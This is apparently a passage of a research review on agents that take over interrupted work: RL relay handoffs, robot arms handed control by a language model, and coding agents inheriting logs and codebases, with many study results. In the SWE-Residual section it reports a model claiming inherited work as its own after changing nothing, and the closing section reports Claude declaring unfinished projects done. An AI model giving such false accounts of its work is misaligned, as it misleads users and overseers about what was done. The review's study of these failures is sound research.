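The simulator's definition of a fall might have been too strict, ending runs that an agent could have rescued. To check, the researchers let SAC agents on Humanoid continue after the simulator registered a fall, and counted an attempt as failed only if it earned less than 500 points, compared with a normal score of about 2,800. The agents still failed 31% of the time when they took over from separately trained SAC agents.

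### Whether value estimates warn of a fall

An agent that could predict its own failure could refuse the handoff or ask for help. SAC agents, like DQN agents, learn to estimate future reward, so Lan and colleagues checked whether these estimates differed between states where the agent later fell and states where it stayed up. When a SAC agent took over from another SAC agent on Humanoid, its estimate averaged 103 before falls and 305 before successes. It averaged 590 in states from the agent's own runs.

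The estimate therefore gives only a weak warning of a fall. Its standard deviation was 136 before falls and 182 before successes. If these figures describe individual states, and the estimates roughly follow bell curves, an alarm set halfway between the averages would miss about 23% of the falls and go off in about 29% of the successful takeovers. On Hopper, such an alarm would be nearly useless because the averages were so close, at 337 and 355. Even before successes, Humanoid's estimates were far below those for the agent's own runs, so a low value partly reflects unfamiliarity rather than danger.

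The Amidar agent's estimates were too high in every kind of unfamiliar state, so they can't be taken at face value. They could still give a useful warning if they were lower before failures than before successes.

### Practising from strangers' states and from old ones

If agents fall because they have never practised from another agent's posture, they could be trained to start from such postures. Lan and colleagues trained extra SAC agents, then trained a new SAC agent that began about 90% of its runs from states in the extra agents' better runs. After 100 steps without a fall, the new agent began another run.

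They chose this over adding the strangers' recorded actions to the new agent's training data because most reinforcement learning methods work poorly with actions that their own policy would not take. Changing the starting state avoids that problem because the agent still learns only from its own actions. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) makes the same point about a related method, Explore-Go, noting that the agent in effect trains normally on a task that differs only in where it starts.

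However, the strangers must be trained too, so using 16 of them meant training 17 agents to get one. To reduce this training, the researchers developed *Self-Trajectory Augmentation*, in which an agent restarts from states in its own earlier runs. An agent's way of moving changes as it learns, so its old states can serve a similar purpose to a stranger's.

The method stores a state if the agent earned enough reward in the 50 steps after it, which suggests the state is controllable. For about 90% of new runs, the program draws five stored states at random and starts from the one where the agent's current estimate of future reward is lowest. The program thus uses this estimate, a weak warning signal, to choose what the agent practises. A single wrong choice does little harm here, whereas a missed warning during a real handoff could lead to a fall.

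This table shows how often the resulting agents fell after taking over from strangers they had not trained with.

| Practice during training | Humanoid, after SAC | Humanoid, after SA-PPO | Walker2d, after SAC | Hopper, after SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 83.8% | 26.9% | 32.6% |
| 1 stranger | 55.7% | 90.8% | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| 2 strangers | 41.5% | 78.8% | 20.0% | 10.2% |
| 4 strangers | 24.0% | 71.9% | 9.0% | 8.6% |
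| 8 strangers | 11.4% | 59.9% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| 16 strangers | 13.2% | 58.1% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Own old states | 5.8% | 25.2% | 7.3% | 9.8% |

On Humanoid, practising with one stranger made the agent perform worse. Lan and colleagues suspect that it adapted too closely to that stranger's runs. More strangers helped, but going from 8 to 16 made almost no difference on Humanoid. Practising from the agent's own old states worked better than practising with strangers on Humanoid, but worse on Hopper. The researchers think the one-legged Hopper robot has so few ways of hopping that the runs of 16 strangers cover nearly all of them.

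Self-Trajectory Augmentation did not harm performance from the usual start. On Humanoid, after three million training steps each, its agents scored 5,899 points and plain SAC agents scored 5,650. Agents trained with 16 stranger agents scored about the same as plain SAC but fell more often from the usual start, in 2.7% of runs compared with 0.6% for plain SAC.

The figures for Self-Trajectory Augmentation are somewhat flattering, because the researchers tuned one setting separately for each robot. This setting controls how good an old state has to be before the agent can restart from it. They report relay results for the four values they tried, and the failure rate after SAC strangers ranged from 4% to 9% on Humanoid and from 10% to 24% on Hopper. Even the worst of these rates is well below the rate for plain SAC.

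Two further comparisons help explain why the method works. Humanoid agents that restarted from random old states, without the rule favouring low estimates, fell in 20% of attempts when taking over from SAC strangers and 64% when taking over from SA-PPO strangers. Plain SAC agents that kept all their old experience to learn from but never restarted from it fell in 34% of attempts after SAC strangers, so remembering old states was evidently not enough without acting from them again.

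### General skill or wider coverage

These gains could mean that agents had learned to balance in general, or only that they had practised from more of the states used in the test. Lan and colleagues favour the first explanation. An agent trained by Self-Trajectory Augmentation had stored more varied states than an ordinary agent, but on the two-dimensional map its stored states still left many of the strangers' states uncovered. The agent could usually continue from those states anyway.

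The results for agents that practised with strangers support the same conclusion. All the strangers in training were SAC agents, but when there were 16 of them, the failure rate after taking over from TD3 strangers also fell from 34% to 8%. The map is weaker evidence because it can't show how far an uncovered state is from the nearest practised one.

Other results look more like coverage. The benefit depended on how many strangers the agent had practised with, and it was smallest for the SA-PPO strangers. Agents taking over from them still fell in 58% of attempts. An agent that had fully mastered balancing would not need practice with a particular style of running. Agents trained by Self-Trajectory Augmentation also kept a single posture and moved the robot into it after each handoff. They seem to have learned a real but limited skill, returning to a familiar way of running from a wider range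 of positions.

Relay evaluation uses only reachable states, so it can't rule out that an agent has memorised a good action for each one. Weltevrede and colleagues point out this limitation in tests of this kind, so they also test agents in unreachable states.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, ran both kinds of test in a small grid world with four rooms. Their agents trained from 40 starting states and differed in how long they continued to explore. One test moved the agent to new positions in the same rooms, which it could have reached in training. The other also moved the doorways, creating states it could not have reached. Agents that had explored more did better in both tests, though their training scores hardly differed. This suggests that, at least in a world this simple, exploring more taught the agents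 something that applied beyond the states they had covered.

### Robot arms that take over from a language model

More recent work measures how quickly an agent's ability declines as it moves away from familiar states. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robot arms in which a language model plans the task and hands control to a learned policy whenever the arm has to handle an object. It defines the policy's *handoff boundary* as the set of observations from which the policy completes a given command with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept. A state can be controllable and still lie outside this policy's boundary.

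Fang and colleagues trained a policy only on short segments of physical contact, such as picking up a stapler, from many different starting positions near the object. They then started it from new positions and measured how far the gripper was from the training trajectories. The policy succeeded in at least 82% of trials within 40 millimetres and 59% of trials beyond 60 millimetres. It generalised beyond the exact positions in its training data, but became less reliable farther from them.

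An older system, Harness VLA, used a policy that had learned whole tasks from their usual start. When the policy failed, the language model repositioned the arm and called the policy again. At that point the gripper was on average 80 millimetres from the training trajectories, and only 37% of these episodes succeeded. The distance may not fully explain the low success rate, because something had already gone wrong in these episodes.

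Robots can also get into unfamiliar states without a handoff. In the failures that *LEAF* (2026) examined, learned policies made small mistakes that took the robot into states their demonstrations barely covered, and then failed to recover. Training on failed runs, labelled as failures, helped little, and policies trained this way solved at most 3 of 31 new task instances on the first attempt.

Fang and colleagues improved the handoff by changing both the policy that takes over and the language model that hands over to it. In randomised scenes, Harness VLA completed 72% of its tasks. Replacing its policy with one that had practised from varied positions raised this to 93%. Keeping the old policy but instructing the language model to bring the gripper close to the object before handing over, and to check the result afterwards, raised it to 86%. With both changes, the system completed 98.4%.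 The instructions work only because the language model is still there to prepare the handoff and to take back control if the grasp fails. An agent that inherits an interrupted task has to start from wherever its predecessor stopped.

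## Coding agents that take over an interrupted repair

A coding agent that takes over an interrupted repair inherits edited files and often a log of every command, result and remark so far. Users cause many of these handoffs by switching to a stronger model when a cheaper one is struggling, or to a cheaper one when the hard part seems done.

Two studies from 2026 measured how well the successor does with and without the predecessor's log, and their results seem to conflict. KC and Budathoki found that agents solved more repair tasks when they had the log. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found that a strong model solved fewer with a weaker model's log than without it.

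Both used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the issue. The issue counts as solved if the program then passes a fixed set of tests that the agent can't see.

### Same files, four records

KC and Budathoki took 75 issues rated as taking a person 15 minutes to four hours. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, started each repair. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the program, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, if it got that far. This produced 181 unfinished repairs.

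At each point a successor received the same files and either the full log, a prose summary, structured notes or no record at all. In the structured notes, software filled in facts such as the changed files and the latest test result. Qwen added what it had understood, what was still uncertain and what might need undoing. The successors were Qwen itself and two other open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2.

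This table gives the median number of events per takeover and the share of repairs solved. An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

| Successor | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
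| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Every kind of record reduced the successor's work, cutting the number of events by 20% to 59%. Successors with a record also read 42–63% fewer tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. This held even for the full log, which made the first prompt about 12 times as long. Without a record, a successor has to rerun tests and work out why each file changed, and the model rereads the growing conversation at every step. These figures don't include the work of writing the summary or notes.

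The gains in solved repairs were smaller and less certain. With the log, Devstral solved 33 repairs that it had failed with the files alone, and failed 6 that it had solved with the files alone. The log's benefit to Qwen and Gemma was barely significant, with p-values of about 0.03 that were not corrected for the nine comparisons. Only Devstral clearly benefited from the summary and notes.

The log helped Devstral most when Qwen had seen a test fail and made a first attempt to fix the problem. The files show the latest edit but not the failure that prompted it. Devstral solved 19.4% of these 31 cases from the files alone and 38.7% with the log.

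No type of record was best in every repair. In one repair to the documentation tool Sphinx, only the successor with structured notes succeeded. Those notes listed the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about Qwen's partial fix. In a repair to the testing tool pytest, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while the successors given the log or the summary succeeded. Each result comes from a single run, so either may be due to chance.

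Li and colleagues saw similar variation in their 739 artificial half-finished tasks. They compared a structured record with an equally long excerpt from the end of the log. All six models met every requirement in more tasks with the structured record, with gains of 7 to 12 percentage points. But the tasks that benefited differed by model, and only 48 scored higher for all six. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks with the structured record and 42.8% with a prose summary, but it did better still with the full history.

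### Finishing a repair and leaving one alone

The overall solved rates cover both completing a repair and preserving one that already works. In 110 of the 181 states, the repair was unfinished. In another 61, the files already passed the hidden tests, although Qwen had not yet stopped working, so the successor only had to avoid breaking them. In the remaining 10, Qwen's edits had broken something that worked before.

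| Successor | Unfinished repairs completed, files only | Unfinished repairs completed, full log | Finished repairs broken, files only | Finished repairs broken, full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23.6% | 27.3% | 7 of 61 | 4 of 61 |
| Gemma | 17.3% | 23.6% | 3 of 61 | 2 of 61 |
| Devstral | 13.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 61 | 3 of 61 |

Even with the best record, successors completed only 24–28% of the unfinished repairs. For Gemma, the summary and the notes slightly lowered the rate, to about 16%.

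Successors that had only the files broke 5–23% of the repairs that were already finished. Their instructions warned them that the task might already be solved and told them to preserve changes that satisfied it. Successors with any kind of record broke 2–8%.

Devstral solved a net 17 more repairs with a summary than from files alone, but 13 of these were repairs that were already finished and that it no longer broke. The overall gain of 9 points is therefore weak evidence that a summary helps an agent complete unfinished work. With the full log, Devstral did complete 12 more unfinished repairs.

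In the 10 cases where Qwen had broken something, the three successors fixed it in 4, 0 and 0 cases when they had only the files, and in 8, 4 and 4 when they also had the log. Ten cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the log may help an agent reject bad work as well as keep good work.

### A strong model inherits a weak model's log

Ganz and colleagues studied what happens when the successor is much stronger or much weaker than its predecessor. They paired a cheap model with an expensive one from the same company, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. They made 58,000 runs across all 500 issues.

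The experiments used seven switch points, chosen from the length of the first model's runs on issues of similar difficulty. About 5% of those runs had ended by the earliest point, and about half by the latest. The comparisons include only issues on which the first model was still working at the switch, so they leave out many of the easy issues.

The successor always kept the edited files. It also received the full log, a summary written by either model, or only a notice that a previous agent had worked on the task.

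To compare these options, the researchers defined *quality recovery* as

quality recovery = 100% × (H − W) / (S − W),

where H is the share of issues solved after the handoff, W is the share the weaker model solves alone, and S is the share the stronger model solves alone. A value of 0% means that the handoff did no better than the weaker model, and 100% means that it did as well as the stronger one.

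When Opus continued from Haiku's full log, it solved 69.2% of issues. Haiku alone solved 60.7% and Opus alone 79.2%, so the handoff recovered (69.2 − 60.7)/(79.2 − 60.7), or about 46%, of the gap between them. Ganz and colleagues report 47% because they calculate this share at each of the seven switch points and average the results.

The costs in this table are averages per issue and include the weaker model's work before the switch.

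| Method | Claude: solved | Claude: recovery | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: recovery | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 0% | $0.40 | 58.7% | 0% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 100% | $0.72 | 83.7% | 100% | $0.47 |
| Handoff with full log | 69.2% | 47% | $1.61 | 67.5% | 36% | $0.36 |
| Handoff with weaker model's summary | 71.8% | 60% | $0.75 | 68.8% | 40% | $0.27 |
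| Handoff with stronger model's summary | 69.6% | 49% | $0.98 | 68.8% | 40% | $0.43 |
| Handoff with edits but no log | 72.4% | 64% | $0.81 | 79.7% | 84% | $0.50 |
| Restart with stronger model | 79.2% | 100% | $0.90 | 83.7% | 100% | $0.51 |

Dropping the log raised the share of issues solved by 3.1 percentage points for Claude (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and by 12.2 points for GPT (9.2 to 15.4).

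The length of the log is probably not what held the stronger model back. On issues of medium difficulty, Luna had taken only 8 to 11 steps before the switch, compared with 35 to 66 for Haiku, yet Luna's log hurt the stronger model's performance more.

The step counts suggest a different reason, which is that Sol treated Luna's account as work it did not need to repeat. Sol took about 17 steps when it solved issues alone. After a handoff, it took about 15 steps of its own without a log or summary, but only about 7 with Luna's log and 8 with a summary. Opus took about 27 steps with or without Haiku's log, so this explanation fits the Claude models less well.

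### Paying for the log and for a restart

With Claude, continuing the log was the most expensive option. Opus had to reread the log at each step, which made each step cost 2.2 times as much as a step after Haiku's summary. For GPT, the ratio was 1.6.

Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures from runs they already had. For the cost, they added the weaker model's cost up to the switch to the cost of the stronger model's own complete run. For the result, they used the result of that complete run, so the restart's score necessarily matches the stronger model's.

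Restarting with Opus was cheaper and more successful than giving it Haiku's log. With GPT, continuing from the log cost 15 cents less per issue than restarting, but the solve rate was 16 points lower. Keeping Luna's edits but dropping its log cost almost as much as restarting, and the solve rate was 4 points lower. Deciding whether a restart is worthwhile in a given case requires a break-even calculation that includes both cost and the chance of success.

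On the hardest issues, handoffs from Haiku with a summary or no log cost less than using Opus from the start and recovered 65–74% of the quality gap. Each comparison covered only about 24 issues.

These results concern restarts with a better model. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examined restarts with the same model, using 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. Under equal token limits, continuing solved more issues at a lower average cost than restarting from scratch in 216 of 224 configurations.

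### Handing the work down

The log had the opposite effect when the weaker model took over from the stronger one: it helped. Haiku solved 65.6% of issues with Opus's log and 60.9% without it, and Luna solved 81.0% with Sol's log and 75.4% without it. The confidence intervals for both drops exclude zero. Removing the log also reduced quality recovery from 50% to 28% for Claude and from 79% to 53% for GPT.

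A weak successor without a log also took more steps after the switch than one that had the predecessor's summary. Haiku took 1.6 times as many, and Luna took twice as many.

Handing a repair down to a cheaper model was reasonable value for money. With Opus's log, Haiku's repairs cost $0.51 per issue, compared with $0.85 for Opus alone and $0.41 for Haiku alone. The GPT handoff kept more of the repair quality but saved little money, costing $0.41 per issue compared with $0.47 for Sol alone.

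### Late requirements and web searches

In SWE-bench Verified, the agent is given the whole task at the start, so a weak model may have settled on a wrong diagnosis by the time it hands over. Ganz and colleagues also tried two kinds of task in which important information arrives later. The successor always received the full log in both.

The first was a set of 535 tasks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, whose requirements arrived one piece per message. Opus recovered 86% of the quality gap when it took over from Haiku, but Haiku recovered only 31% when it took over from Opus. The successor's strength matters more than the first model's because nobody can fully solve such a task until the last requirement arrives, and by then the successor has taken over.

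In the second experiment, GPT models answered 200 hard questions by searching the web. Sol recovered 96% of the gap when it continued Luna's search, compared with 36% in coding. The difference could arise because a page Luna found is still useful to the next model, while a half-written repair depends on a diagnosis that may be wrong. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Even there, the handoff saved little work. After Luna's 23 steps, Sol needed another 30 on average, compared with 33 when it started from scratch. The whole run cost more than abandoning Luna's search and restarting with Sol. Neither experiment included a handoff without the log, so a strong model might have done even better if it had received less of the weak model's work.

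### Who wrote the log and who reads it

The successor's ability relative to its predecessor's explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. The successors in KC and Budathoki's experiment were probably no stronger than Qwen, which had written the log. Qwen solved the most repairs when given only the files, and Devstral solved the fewest and gained the most from the log. The experiment therefore resembles the handoffs from Opus to Haiku and from Sol to Luna, in which the log also helped.

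Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about weak predecessors in *SWE-Router*. Their system lets a cheap model explore an issue for a few steps and uses its log only to decide whether to call an expensive one. The expensive model then starts again from the original task, because reading the cheap model's reasoning tended to bias it towards the same mistakes.

In their conversation experiments, Khraishi and colleagues tried every pairing of nine models. Besides the questions about a short passage, they used a test in which each of three messages adds instructions that software can check, such as required words or a maximum length. One model wrote the first two answers and another wrote the third.

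GPT-5-nano, a weak model, scored 6 to 13 points higher after each of the other eight models than after its own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost 8 points lower than usual after GPT-5-nano. The earlier model's ability does not explain every result, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher after every other model, even GPT-5-nano. The score also covers the instructions from earlier messages, so a good predecessor's work may raise its successor's score.

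Khraishi and colleagues then split the change in score when model B follows model A into separate parts:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + error.

Here μ is the average change over all pairings, α(A) is the effect of A's answers on whoever follows, and β(B) is B's tendency to gain or lose when it follows someone else. This sum accounts for 70% of the variation between pairings in the passage test and 74% in the instruction test. The correlation between the two tests was about 0.6 for a model's influence as predecessor and about 0.2 for its tendency to gain or lose as successor. With only nine models these correlations are rough, but they suggest that a model's value as a predecessor is easier to predict than its skill as a successor.

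*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a small experiment with single programs, suggests why it matters so much who wrote the earlier work. It compared small models that saw their own failed program with models that tried again without seeing it. Seeing the program raised the share of nearly identical retries from 2–14% to 33–68%. Larger models copied about as much as smaller ones, but it hurt their results less because their failed programs were better starting points. If successors rely on a log in the same way, whether it helps or hurts them will depend on how good it is.

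An agent can also get confused by a history it wrote itself. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had seven coding agents pause a task, work on four others from the same project and then return to it. Each task had its own copy of the files, so the other work could not damage it, but interruption still lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The agents confused the requirements of different tasks and lost track of what they had done. Selecting the relevant history and keeping a short summary of each task's progress raised one agent program's results by 5.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the model.

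### What the successor knows about the log

The two main studies also presented the log differently. KC and Budathoki put it in the successor's instructions, under a heading that identified it as a previous agent's work, alongside their warning to check it against the files. Ganz and colleagues left the log in the conversation as though the successor had written it, and did not mention the change of model.

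Ganz and colleagues presented the log in the same way in both directions, so the failure to mention the switch can't explain why the log helped in one direction and hurt in the other. That omission could still have made a weak model's log more harmful. Their comparison doesn't rule this out, because the successors without a log did learn that a previous agent had worked on the task.

They therefore ran an extra test with Claude, adding a message that an agent using a different model had done the earlier work. Quality recovery rose from 48% to 55%, compared with 64% when they dropped the log. (The baseline differs slightly from the main result because this test covers a slightly different set of issues.) The message would account for nearly half of the benefit of dropping the log. But the share of solved issues rose by only 1.2 points, and similar comparisons have margins of error of about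 1.5 to 2 points, so that increase may be due to chance. They did not repeat the test with GPT, where dropping the log made a much larger difference. Unlike KC and Budathoki, they also didn't instruct Opus to check Haiku's claims.

*Escalate on Failure* (2026) contains an accidental test of the same idea. A single model made four quick attempts at each programming exercise, then retried the unsolved ones with longer reasoning. When it retried in a fresh conversation, it solved 21 of 24 exercises in one run and 17 of 23 in another. When it continued the old conversation, it solved 15 or 16 of about 25. In one more fresh-conversation run, a note wrongly attributed the earlier attempts to another model, and the model solved 16 of 21. This rate is within the range of the correctly informed runs, so the false attribution had no visible effect, though the numbers are too small to rule one out.

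How the successor receives the edits may also matter. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small monitor to stop runs of Qwen3.6-27B that seemed likely to fail. The same model then started again without the log. In one version, it could inspect and apply the old edits, which came with a warning that they were unverified. Qwen solved 66.6% of issues without interruption, 66.8% when restarted from the original files, and 71.8% when restarted with the old edits available.

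Restarting with the old edits as an option rescued more runs that would have failed than a plain restart did. When the monitor stopped runs that would have succeeded, a plain restart failed in 27.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the old edits were available. Restarting with optional edits used 44% more tokens than letting every run finish, but the plain restart also got a fresh budget of steps and gained almost nothing.

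Here the same model began the repair and took it over, and starting without the log worked better than starting with it. But KC and Budathoki found that a log helped when a model took over from itself. The monitor had picked out runs that were going badly, whereas KC and Budathoki interrupted good and bad runs alike. The quality of the particular run may therefore matter more than the general ability of the model that produced it.

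### Mistakes that remain in the files

Dropping a weak model's log does not remove the model's influence on the agent that takes over. Without the log, Opus's solve rate was still 6.8 points lower than when it started from the original files, and Sol's was 4.0 points lower. The remaining difference must come from the edits or from the notice about a previous agent.

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the files alone. They collected repairs and other tasks that one model had submitted as complete although the hidden tests still failed. A second model received the original request and the resulting files, but no log or warning. Most of the tasks came from DeepSWE, a set of longer programming jobs, and the typical set of inherited files already passed 98.4% of its tests.

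| Successor on DeepSWE tasks | Solved from original files | Solved from inherited files |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

The agent that did best when starting from the original files came third when starting from inherited ones, so a score earned on original files would be a poor guide to choosing a successor. The agents always looked at the inherited changes, and none discarded them to start over. In 59–88% of the failed runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The agents passed 73–88% of those tests when they started from the original files, so most were within their ability.

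In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked through the inherited code, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and submitted without changing a file. In its final message, it claimed the work as its own. GPT-6 Sol was more critical. In 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers sampled, it had identified the defect but tried and failed to repair it.

Every inherited state in *SWE-Residual* was wrong by design, so an agent that distrusted everything would do well there. It could do badly on KC and Budathoki's 61 finished repairs, where the right choice was to leave the files alone. A fair test needs both kinds of state, and the instructions should not reveal which kind the agent has received.

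### Comparisons still missing

Neither of the two main designs can separate the effect of the log's quality from that of its reader's ability. In each of Ganz and colleagues' pairs, the weaker reader got the better log and the stronger reader got the worse one. Handoffs from one Opus run to another, and from one Haiku run to another, would show how much each factor contributes. KC and Budathoki did try all nine pairings of their three models, including handoffs from Devstral to Qwen. The log reduced the number of events in every pairing, but for the additional pairings they report effort and not the share of repairs solved.

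The effect of the warning is equally hard to isolate. KC and Budathoki gave it to every successor, even those that received only files, while Ganz and colleagues gave it to none. Comparing the studies doesn't help much, because they also used different models, agent software and selections of issues. A direct test would be to give a strong model the same weak log with and without an instruction to verify it, then repeat this with a weak model and a strong log.

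KC and Budathoki also had no baseline in which the successors started over from the original code. Their results show that a log makes inherited files easier to use, but not whether the successors would have solved more repairs by starting over.

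## Coding agents that inherit a long-lived codebase

An agent that takes over a half-finished repair can often discard the edits and return to the original code, but starting again is rarely practical with a program that people have used for years. Its programmers may have left without recording why it works as it does, and customers or other programs may depend on its behaviour, including its bugs. A repair also comes with a stated goal, whereas an old codebase contains behaviour that no request mentions and no test covers.

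Experiments on inherited code differ in who wrote the code. In some, the agent inherits code written by people, which may be hard to follow. In others, it inherits code the same model wrote earlier, which may contain mistakes the model is likely to repeat. Few test a model on code written by a different model, as *SWE-Residual* did for single tasks.

### Tidy and messy code

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models break code more often when people would find it hard to read. The researchers asked models to make 5,000 short Python programs, written by contestants in programming competitions, easier to maintain without changing what they did. A program counted as broken if it then failed its tests. The researchers measured readability with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns such as deep nesting,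 and called a program healthy if it scored at least 9.

All five medium-sized open-weight models broke healthy programs less often than unhealthy ones. Qwen3-Coder broke 19% of healthy programs and 28% of unhealthy ones, and Gemma 3 broke 44% and 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% and 16%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the same model ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it broke 4% and 5%, probably in part because it attempted less. It mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, and CodeHealth stayed the same in 61–69% of the programs that still worked.

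CodeHealth is a poor predictor for any single program. Decision trees that combined it with program length and the model's uncertainty separated broken programs from intact ones only slightly better than guessing. Programs with low scores may also have solved harder problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, the company behind the score.

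In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) better isolated the effect of code cleanliness by giving Claude Code the same task in a tidy and a messy version of one program. Starting from six existing codebases, agents degraded three tidy ones, for example by duplicating logic and adding dead code, and cleaned up three messy ones. Tests checked that behaviour stayed the same. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times per version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the tidy versions and 92.1% in the messy ones.

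The agent did read 7% fewer tokens in the tidy versions, and it returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. Most of the token savings came from tasks that spanned several modules. Tidying saved no tokens on tasks centred on one complicated piece of code, because the cleanup had spread the same logic over more functions. Token use also varied by chance, with the highest count in ten identical runs typically 2.5 times the lowest. Both researchers work for SonarSource, whose software measured how tidy the code was.

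### Agents that build on their own code

An agent's code can pass every test and still behave slightly differently from the code it replaces. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes later issues harder to fix in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They deleted the bodies of some functions in real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the existing tests but did not already fix the issue the agent would face next. The same model then tried to fix that issue twice, once starting from its own rewrite and once from the developers' original code.

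Across four models and four sets of tasks, the agents did worse with their own code in 12 of 16 comparisons, better in three and equally well in one. Most of the drops were between 3 and 8 percentage points, and the largest, for GLM 4.7, was 13.

Standard measures of complexity did not explain which tasks failed. The clearest clue was a change in how the rewritten code checked inputs or handled errors, such as returning an empty value where the original raised an error. Among tasks that the agent solved from only one of the two versions, the odds that it had succeeded with the human version were 1.8 times as high when the rewrite contained such a change. However, a language-model judge traced the failing test to the change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, so most failures remain unexplained.

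*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three successive tasks from a project's real history. The study ran each later task both from the developers' code and from code with the agent's own earlier changes, always in a fresh session. Five coding systems, each with two models, solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code.

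The difference was much larger when the agent also had to pass the tests for earlier tasks. This table separates the later tasks by whether the agent's own code failed any of those tests at the start.

| Agent's own starting code | Number of later tasks | All tests passed, from developers' code | All tests passed, from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
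| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Part of the gap in the top row comes from the scoring, which counts failures that were there when the agent started and that nobody had told it about or asked it to fix. But those failures also hindered new work. When only the new task was scored, agents still solved it 7.6 points less often. In one case, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting text into lines, reused it in the next task, and failed. It solved that same task when it started from the developers' code.

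Once the agent's code passed the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Patel and colleagues' agents did worse even with code that passed, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the results on the 647 tasks don't rule out a drop of up to 4 points in solving the new task alone. Patel and colleagues' agents also rewrote whole functions from scratch, which leaves more room for unnoticed changes than the small edits that Pan and colleagues requested. The developers' own edits for those tasks had a median length of 17 lines.

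*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write a program from scratch and then extend it in three to eight stages, called checkpoints. One program starts by searching Python files for text and later has to handle other languages and search by code structure. The agent sees only descriptions of what the program should do, never the tests, and starts each stage without the earlier conversation.

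No agent completed every stage of any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed all tests at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% excluding tests carried over from earlier stages. The average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the first checkpoint to the last.

The code also became more lopsided. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a mass,

mass = C × √L,

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L its number of lines. *Erosion* is the share of total mass in functions with more than ten paths. If a program has one function of 100 lines with 16 paths (mass 160) and four of 25 lines with 5 paths each (mass 25 each), its erosion is 160/260, or 62%. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 human-run Python projects. It rose during 77% of agent runs and over the history of 53% of the human projects. These figures don't compare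 people and agents on the same work, since a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a human commit may change a few lines.

Erosion is probably not the main reason the agents failed. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Even with such instructions, erosion still grew from stage to stage for most of the models tested.

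Maintainers can also keep instructions and settings for agents in the project itself. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that, after projects adopted coding agents, code quality worsened 1.7 to 2 times as much in those with the least developed AI practices as in the rest. This association may not be causal, because maintainers who write instructions for agents may be more careful in other ways.

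### Projects that outlast a session

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so developers often run large projects as a chain of sessions with the same model. Each session starts with no memory of the earlier ones but inherits the files they produced. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a way to manage such a chain. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and supplies its tools and instructions.

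Claude failed in two main ways on projects such as a copy of Anthropic's chat website. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that much of the program worked, and declare the job done.

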